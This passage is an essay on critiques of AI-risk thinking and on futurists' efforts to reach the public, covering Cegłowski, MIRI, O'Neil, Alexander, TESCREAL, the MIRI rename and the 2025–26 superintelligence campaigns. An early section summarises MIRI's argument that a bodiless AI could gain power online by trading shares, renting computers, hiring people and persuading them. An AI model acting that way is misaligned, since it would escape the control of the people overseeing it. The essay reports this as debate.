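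Some of Cegłowski's inside arguments address the brain-in-a-box image. He points out that an AI on a server would have no body and would have to talk people into helping it. He argues that a superintelligence might not be able to talk people into much, just as Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. Cegłowski also denies that intelligence belongs to individual minds. The castaways in the sitcom *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat, and he thinks Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island.

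Cegłowski was in effect calling the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a waste of time, and MIRI answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argues that a program without a body needs only an internet connection, because it can trade shares, rent computers and hire freelancers, including one to put the cat in its carrier. It adds that people are easier to persuade than cats because they act on abstract ideas. This is a good answer for a machine with an internet connection, but it doesn't apply to one without.

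MIRI's answer to *Gilligan's Island* changes the image even more. MIRI tells readers to picture a server farm as "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is one of the many thin computers in a rack) rather than one colossal Einstein. The Einsteins would share every new insight and start with everything humanity had already learned. MIRI therefore answers two criticisms of the isolated mind by describing many minds that draw on human society.

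Cegłowski also argued that an AI would need a long childhood among people. MIRI replied with some arithmetic about doctors. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has

20 × 250 × 20 = 100,000 patient visits,

about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would have roughly 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. The comparison assumes that a record teaches as much as a meeting with a patient, which is doubtful. But it shows how a machine could learn from society without growing up in it.

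MIRI ends its response to Cegłowski with a list of five beliefs, and says that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to him. One is that self-improvement could double a machine's abilities in a time closer to weeks than to years. Another is that a machine could become more powerful without becoming kinder. None of the five requires the machine to be alone, bodiless or in a basement, so rejecting the brain-in-a-box image would not weaken MIRI's main argument.

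Cegłowski's outside arguments are about the believers and what kind of people the belief turns them into. He says the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman. He calls the forecast "Religion 2.0" because its followers hope to build a god and perhaps receive eternal life. He accuses Silicon Valley's believers of "AI cosplay", meaning that they imitate the scheming superintelligence they fantasise about, and his favourite example is Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. He also dislikes hearing rationalists call ineffective people "non-player characters", a term for the background figures in video games.

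These outside arguments mix two claims. Cegłowski thinks that the forecast is probably false because it resembles earlier religious hopes, and that believing it makes people behave badly. The second claim could be right even if a dangerous superintelligence were certain to arrive. MIRI similarly argues that the physicist Leo Szilard's temperament would be a poor guide to how much governments should spend on nuclear security.

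MIRI's main objection to the outside view is that people can use it just as easily against the truth. A heckler can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says it is 5. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and only the results show which can. But Cegłowski's comparison with failed prophecies is more than mockery, because most people who predicted the imminent transformation of the world were wrong. MIRI accepts that this is a reason to begin with doubt. He and MIRI disagree over how much the comparison should count after someone has heard the detailed arguments.

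### O'Neil and Alexander

Cegłowski quoted Joi Ito's complaint that AI's builders were mostly young white men who hoped that machines would spare them the mess of politics. Cathy O'Neil developed this kind of criticism in *Know Thy Futurist*, a Boston Review essay from October 2017. She sorts futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future.

| View of the future | O'Neil's examples | Her description of the group |
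|---|---|---|
| Expects a singularity and welcomes it | Kurzweil, people planning floating cities | Very rich, mostly white men who have never experienced oppression |
| Expects a singularity and worries | LessWrong, effective altruists, perhaps Elon Musk | Mostly men, sympathetic but simplistic about present problems |
| Praises technology without mentioning a singularity | Paid speakers, corporate futurists | Salespeople who want to be richer and more famous |
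| Doubts the singularity and worries | O'Neil herself | Mostly women, gay men and people of colour, with little money or influence |

She accuses the first group of having an "I win" blind spot, meaning they think a system must be good if it works well for them. She is more worried about algorithms already in use, which reject job applicants, lengthen prison sentences and send more police to neighbourhoods that already have too many. Her essay begins by mocking an "omnipotent artificial intelligence", but most of it is about wealth and social position. She would presumably have made the same complaint about rich men who expected a global brain.

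The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to O'Neil in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He mainly objects that she describes everyone's class, race and sex but never asks whether their forecasts are true. In his retelling, she argues that the first three groups are wrong because they contain the wrong people, so there will be no singularity. O'Neil doesn't explicitly draw that conclusion, and she says she wants to understand futurists' motives, "however unscientifically". But she calls the forecasts "sci-fi fantasies" and gives almost no reason why they couldn't come true.

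Alexander also says that she misunderstands the singularity, because her examples, such as longer lives and medical breakthroughs, might arrive without it. This is largely fair, although some of the people she describes want both the singularity and these advances. He is less fair when he accuses her of implying that only privileged white men could care about being healthy. She wrote that rich futurists talk about medical breakthroughs in public, which doesn't imply that nobody else should want them.

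Alexander also objects that the groups she describes often cooperate. The organisers of an AI conference at Asilomar, California, were mainly interested in the far future, but they invited leading experts on biased algorithms, and the participants signed principles that covered both subjects. Jed McCaleb, who founded a Bitcoin exchange, gave $500,000 to MIRI. Alexander compares the supposed conflict to one between climate scientists who study hurricanes and those who study drowned cities. His examples show that some people care about both kinds of problem, but not how the movement as a whole divides its money and attention.

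O'Neil also wrote that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world where algorithms already treat them as losers. Alexander answers that after a bad singularity the average person would be dead. He is right if she meant it literally. But she may have meant that a worker has no more control over an ordinary scheduling program than over a superintelligence. That would be a reasonable point about power, but not about the size of the danger.

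Alexander compared O'Neil to Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman whose 1733 novel about 1999 portrayed a world in which little had changed and Catholics were still very bad. Alexander thought that commentators increasingly wrote about technology in this spirit. Cegłowski's talk had annoyed him too, but it now looked pretty good to him because about half of it was real argument.

On O'Neil's blog, a reader of mathbabe's *Essays* (2017) suggested a different chart, based on the historian Richard Landes's work on apocalyptic movements. It would at least sort people mainly by their beliefs and plans (whether they expect a catastrophe or a transformation, and whether they plan to bring it about themselves). It would also sort them by whether their movement has a hierarchy.

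### What a group's agreement is worth

A claim doesn't become false because rich men believe it, but most people can't check a long argument about superintelligence themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the people making it. Cegłowski supports the outside view with an essay by Alexander himself. As a young man, Alexander read several alternative histories and found each convincing, although they contradicted one another. He decided he couldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments. Cegłowski thinks people should be equally wary of arguments about superintelligence, because many of its believers are clever enough to win an argument whether or not they are right.

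How much their agreement should count depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose that five people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If all five work separately and answer yes, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1.

If one person who is right 70% of the time works out the answer and the other four copy it, the odds that the answer is right are only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. A close-knit group that reads the same blogs is more like the copiers, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. It would be evidence that the group is wrong only if its members did worse than a coin toss on this kind of question.

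A blind spot also affects some questions more than others. Someone whom hiring algorithms have always favoured may easily overlook the people those algorithms reject, but it is less clear why that person would misjudge how fast a machine could improve its own design. O'Neil's criticism therefore applies more strongly to futurists' judgments about which problems matter most than to their forecasts of what machines will do. Her own group could have blind spots too. Alexander noticed that all five worrying technologies she listed were forms of algorithmic bias.

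### TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined TESCREAL, the most ambitious of the hostile labels, while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In the June 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that it stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of organised transhumanism, and cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

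Torres argues that these movements grew out of one another and share many members. Most of them, Torres says, look forward to a future in which trillions of people live among the stars, and expect general AI to get them there. Torres thinks companies are trying to build such an AI because of this hope as well as for profit. The hope also explains, in Torres's view, why people who fear AI have so much in common with people who want to speed up its development, since both groups think that everything depends on general AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time.

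In the article, Torres calls transhumanism a secular religion in which AI takes the place of God. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and Torres fears that longtermists who take such numbers seriously will neglect or harm people alive now. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Torres thinks that eugenic ideas about intelligence persist in these movements. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent in the 1990s and the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist.

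DAIR, Gebru's institute, puts more weight on power. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, it says that people building general AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, links the label to talk of cults and traces the problem to a willingness to use people as instruments. The brain-in-a-box image plays almost no part in these criticisms. Torres describes an extremely crowded future, and the objections about eugenics and billionaires would apply just as much if the superintelligence were a network.

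Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label "TESCREAL" can help outsiders see what people who disagree have in common. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, both assume that the world will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape its future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech, and whose quarrels a medieval peasant might need the phrase "liberal democracy" to understand. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the label's seven ideas as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

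The dispute is about philosophy as well as facts. Brennan thinks it is really about facts, because anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would put AI first, whatever their philosophy. But Brennan's own example shows that people who accept the same estimate of a risk can favour different policies because of their philosophy. The philosopher Toby Ord gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. Brennan says this should lead most people to give climate change a bit more priority, but should lead longtermists to seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

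Torres and Brennan also disagree about Yudkowsky's most notorious proposal. In *Time* magazine, he supported military strikes on data centres to delay general AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres takes this as proof of how far such people will go. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing the enforcement of an international treaty, and that governments have weighed other dangers against nuclear war since 1945. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, but Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce one without threatening force.

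David Wood, a former smartphone executive who calls himself both a transhumanist and a singularitarian, makes a more personal defence in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He says that he is "a T but not an L", because he wants to help people who are alive today and longtermism doesn't guide his decisions. He argues that blaming him for longtermism is like calling every atheist a murderer because Stalin was one. Yet Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. This is a serious problem with the definition, because it would include Wood even though he rejects the ideology that Torres considers especially dangerous.

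Wood's comparison doesn't answer Torres's historical claims about who founded and paid for particular organisations, which could be true even if the members hold varied opinions. Wood also admits that both the singularity and transhumanism have a "shadow" of bad attitudes, such as complacency about risk, which can stop outsiders from taking the main ideas seriously. He offers his own acronym, CASHAP, for the attitudes he thinks people should really worry about, though he says they needn't go together.

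*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the language Torres and Gebru use to describe futurists' hopes for heaven on earth to Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If that history is right, the critics as well as the futurists have inherited ideas from theology, but that doesn't make either side wrong.

### Who gets a hearing in 2025 and 2026

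The dispute over TESCREAL continued after the paper came out. In January 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarised it for readers interested in AI ethics. That July, James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticised the label on the left-wing podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), and discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like. For them, the argument is partly about whether the left should have a futurism.

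The clearest recent attack on the image, by Microsoft researcher Glen Weyl, did not label the people who believe in it. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl argued that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. In his view, superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* lists his examples as religions, corporations, markets and democracies. His objection to a separate machine would apply whoever wanted to build it.

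The comparison with religion has lasted too. The blog Boing Boing praised Cegłowski's talk in *AI alarmism* (2016), where a science fiction writer called superintelligence a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again, quoting Cegłowski's line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but leaving out the end of his sentence, "given our current technology". The omission makes a remark about the technology of 2016 seem permanently true. Researchers in 2026 can observe and test the behaviour of AI agents, and they had nothing like these agents in 2016.

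The forecast has gained much more respectable supporters, so newspapers can now report fears about superintelligence without interviewing singularitarians. In 2017 MIRI was already listing well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, to show that concern about advanced AI wasn't confined to cranks. By 2026 Hinton was writing about an intelligence explosion with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a US senator had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

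It is harder to tell whether this has helped the older groups. Pollsters found widespread fear of AI after the public warnings about rogue agents in autumn 2026, but they seldom asked about rationalists or transhumanists. People may take warnings from laboratory staff seriously because the staff have seen the systems at work, and still think LessWrong is a cult. They may also trust the laboratories less, because the companies are building what their employees fear. The October 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence drew support from Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope, and few of their admirers are likely to have heard of the Singularity Institute.

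## What have futurists done to reach other audiences?

Some futurists have known for years that outsiders find them strange. They have taken advice from a television professional, renamed an institute and offered friendlier pictures of superintelligence. More recently they have recruited actors, politicians and religious leaders. These efforts have often brought publicity, but hardly anybody has checked whether they changed people's minds.

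### Advice from Oprah's side of the business

In the summer of 2010 Robert Tercek, a media expert who had worked with Oprah Winfrey, gave a talk called "What Geeks Can Learn from Gurus" at a transhumanist conference at Harvard. Ayesha and Parag Khanna reported his advice in *The Singularity's Branding Problem*, an article for Big Think. He told futurists to be easy to follow and honest about the challenges. He also told them to build rapport, with "No Jargon, No Freaks, No Weirdness", to appeal to emotional instinct instead of intellect, and to inspire action by talking about today as well as the future.

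The Khannas thought most people had no idea how much technology was about to change their lives. Futurists explained the science but not what it would do for an ordinary person, so people got their pictures of the future from *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films.

They expected Tercek's method to work well with "the standard Oprah audience", but thought younger people also needed to see that the future would be fun. Their example was Heather Knight's company, Marilyn Monrobot, which made cute robot companions. They guessed that young people would like these at least as much as the prospect of retiring later because of better healthcare. They wrote that the movement was offering people under and over 30 "neither the fun nor the meaning" that interested them.

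The Khannas did not base this advice on a survey, and only part of it concerns how people picture superintelligence. "No Freaks" is about who speaks for the movement. A cute robot companion changes the picture because it has a body and keeps somebody company. The Seismic Foundation's message test later gave some support to Tercek's advice to talk about today, as messages about jobs and children did better than those about extinction. His advice to appeal to instinct would have been harder for the rationalists to accept, because they attract members by promising to help them reason better.

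### A blander name

The Singularity Institute had jargon in its name. A LessWrong post from June 2012, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, describes a possible supporter who sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity", apparently read no further, and replied by criticizing Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change. The summary didn't mention accelerating change. The institute was concerned with an intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not other technologies were speeding up.

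One reader replied that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another doubted that a better name would have won the academic over, since many of the institute's other premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. A third pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who were "at home with weird ideas". Suggestions for a new name included Cyberdyne Systems, the company that creates Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and "Center for AI Safety", which many readers liked. One reader worried that any mention of safety would remind strangers of Hollywood, and another thought "machine" sounded too much like robots.

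The post's author thought a name change within the next year very unlikely, but it came seven months later, partly because Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012. MIRI (2013) explained that the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so a general name is safer. The new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited a shift towards technical research, though the mission stayed the same.

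In *The Singularity Wars*, a history of the two organisations, a supporter praises the institute for dropping "two taboo words at once". The second was "artificial intelligence", which software companies had avoided since the field's disappointments in the early 1990s. The supporter had worked for a company that didn't use the phrase even in private, although one of its founders had a master's degree in AI. Avoiding the phrase later stopped being an advantage, because AI became the most fashionable phrase in the industry.

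Some supporters missed the old name. In the comments on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one commenter suspected that nostalgia explained their dislike of the change. Another suggested imagining that the institute had always been called MIRI and was now proposing to rename itself the Singularity Institute.

The institute mainly tried to reach researchers, and it did less to reach the public after the change. It had sold the Summit, its best-known public event, and passed its work on teaching rationality to a separate organisation. In *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) mentioned "major changes" to the institute's communications strategy and the departure of Michael Anissimov, who had handled much of its public communication. The newsletter also describes a workshop on logic and probability with four participants.

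MIRI didn't publish a comparison of how people reacted to the two names or report how many researchers it had consulted. In the newsletter, it also celebrated a successful fundraiser, but the fundraiser ended ten days before the announcement, so its success isn't evidence of whether donors preferred the new name. The new name sounds like a university department, which may well have made it easier to hire mathematicians, but Cegłowski still criticized the institute more than three years later.

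### Friendlier pictures

Other futurists tried to change the brain-in-a-box image. Heylighen, a cyberneticist who argued that superintelligence would need a network, made the most deliberate attempt. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), he wrote that a realistic model of a future society would be complex and abstract, whereas a utopia needs "a simple and appealing picture". He settled on the global brain as a compromise and called it the most satisfactory vision "for me", without claiming that it would appeal to others.

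In much of the essay, Heylighen talks about today, as Tercek later recommended. He starts with an online route planner that the Brussels public transport company introduced in spring 2001. He imagines adding a satellite receiver and a wireless connection, so that travellers could get directions as they walked, pay automatically and share buses that changed their routes to pick up waiting passengers. This is easy to picture and rather pleasant, and phones now do a good deal of it. But it doesn't feel much like superintelligence, and it becomes harder to see why anyone should find the global brain exciting as Heylighen makes it more familiar.

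He also suggests that religious believers might see it as a union with God, that humanists might see it as humanity creating something with godlike powers, and that people who regard the Earth as a living organism might find a kind of secular religion in it. This is the closest he comes to matching the image to audiences, and he offers no evidence that any of these groups adopted it.

The global brain drew its own objections. In 2000, Heylighen wrote in *The superorganism*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that the most common objection to seeing society as a single organism was that it sounded totalitarian. Words such as "control" and "collective" reminded some people of Stalin, while others thought of the Borg from *Star Trek*. He answered that a network solves more problems when its members think differently, and that even ant colonies find food more efficiently when some ants leave the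 path. He asked whether readers would rather be a sociable termite or a solitary cockroach, and conceded that neither option was very attractive.

His 2002 essay has a better answer to people who fear that a machine will escape. The global brain consists of its users, so it would stop existing if they all stopped using it. That is less comforting to one person who wants to leave, since everyone else would keep using it.

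Heylighen and Goertzel discussed the same fear in their interview for H+ Magazine, but neither claimed that any audience preferred the global brain to a single machine. Heylighen came closest to discussing audience preferences when he admitted that his forecast of steady change "may seem defeatist to Singularitarians and other transhumanist enthusiasts".

He told people who feared being absorbed into a collective mind that culture already determines most of their decisions, such as which side of the road to drive on and whether to eat with a fork. A global brain could at least record its reasons, which they could then examine and reject. Goertzel wasn't sure they would want to. He thought a global brain might give more freedom to the few people who valued it, while encouraging habits of mind that left nearly everyone else not wanting freedom. This answer would probably make anyone who already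 had the fear more worried.

In an online collection of his quotations, Goertzel makes a gentler case, imagining people becoming machines slowly enough to feel that they are turning into a new kind of humanity, not being "supplanted by something alien". This puts the audience in the place of the lone machine in the box. It might reassure people who fear a hostile machine, but it could easily repel those who dislike mind uploading.

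The global brain reached some general readers through HuffPost's *The Road to Superintelligence* (2014), which summarised Heylighen's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013). The article's writer said that modern theorists could describe the coming world so well that the present one seemed "hopelessly barbaric and painfully primitive", which seems unlikely to build rapport with general readers. The paper's title wasn't much gentler. The paper again put the network in place of a single machine, but a reader who fears losing control may not care whether an omnipotent intelligence is in one place or many.

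A different attempt began among people connected with Singularity University. In Transformative Tech's *Humanizing the Singularity*, the founder of a network for technology that supports well-being recalls a friend telling her that she was "feminizing the Singularity". The first reader to comment asked, "What do you mean by Singularity?" Women made up almost half the company founders in the network founder's academy in its first year, 2018, and more than half the next year, though she says it ran no recruitment campaign aimed at women. These figures are striking compared with the surveys of transhumanists. But the academy attracted people who wanted to start companies, and the technology was mostly meant to help people with their inner lives and relationships. The figures show that women will join a group on the edge of the futurist world, but not that a new picture of superintelligence drew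 them.

### A blunt book

By 2025 MIRI was trying to reach the public again, in a very different style. On 16 September, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its argument. In a review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a disagreement about tactics among people who fear AI. Moderates think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of "focus-group-tested" language and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Alexander notes that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is the better publicity.

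Soares wanted to reach public figures as well as ordinary readers. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his announcement on LessWrong, he wrote that if such people simply started talking about the danger, it would no longer seem like something "to be discussed in hushed tones". MIRI's supporters also cared about rapport, although the message was blunt. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity admitted that some people find Yudkowsky's other writing "off-putting or arrogant", but thought the book was more measured and didn't condescend.

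The campaign's main image, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the Earth with an ominous red glow rather than a brain or a box. It directs attention to the victims and leaves readers to imagine the machine. A summary on Kris Yotam's wiki begins with the idea that developers "grow" modern AI systems, whereas in the basement Yudkowsky described in 2011, programmers wrote the crucial code themselves. The word "anyone" in the title also covers large companies as well as small teams.

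The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and number eight for hardback non-fiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Its website lists coverage by the BBC, CNN, NPR, AARP (an organisation for older Americans) and *War Room*, Steve Bannon's political programme. Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, also endorsed it. Fifteen years after the Khannas' article, an argument about superintelligence had reached something like Oprah's audience.

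None of this shows how many readers the book persuaded. Bestseller lists count sales, and the authors' supporters had urged one another to order copies in advance, so many early buyers must already have agreed with the title. One LessWrong reader wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews. Another answered that bookshops pay attention to the list, so a high position may later have put the book in front of strangers. A survey of readers before and after they read the book would have been more informative than sales or reviews.

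### Signatures from outside technology

Public figures did start talking about superintelligence, though not necessarily because of the book. On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters who seldom appear together, including Bannon and his fellow conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed.

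The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It doesn't describe what a superintelligent machine would look like, so people can sign it whether they imagine a brain in a box, imagine a million cooperating programs, or have never thought about the question. The campaign relied on its messengers instead of an image. A person who would ignore a singularitarian might listen to Beck or Fry, even if they disliked the other.

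Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported on the statement soon after its release, when more than 29,000 people had signed it. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

The number of signatures is again a better measure of publicity than of persuasion. In the poll published with the statement, 64 percent of American adults, or roughly 170 million people, wanted superintelligence banned or delayed. Even if every signatory were American, fewer than one in a thousand of those people had signed, so the campaign could gain many times more signatures without changing anyone's mind. To measure persuasion, pollsters would have had to ask Beck's listeners or Fry's admirers what they thought before and after hearing about the statement.

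### The campaigns of 2026

The institute's next campaign gave people something to support as well as something to oppose. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, released in March 2026, presents a choice between AI that replaces people and trustworthy AI that strengthens human abilities, dignity and communities. Its page shows van Gogh's *The Red Vineyard*, in which people harvest grapes together, a very different image from a brain in a box. The painting is sociable, like the future Heylighen wanted people to visualise, but it shows no network or superintelligence.

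The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also reports a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The pollsters had people choose between opposing statements, so the result depends partly on how unattractive the alternative was. They conducted the survey on 19 and 20 February, before the declaration came out. It may have helped the institute find a popular message, but it can't show that the message, or the vineyard, persuaded anyone.

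In July, employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries on 28 July, 70 of them with comments. The signatories know far more about AI than most actors do, and their views are harder to dismiss as those of outsiders influenced by films. They may also have more to lose by signing. 267 of them signed anonymously, which protects their jobs but makes it harder for them to persuade people who know them.
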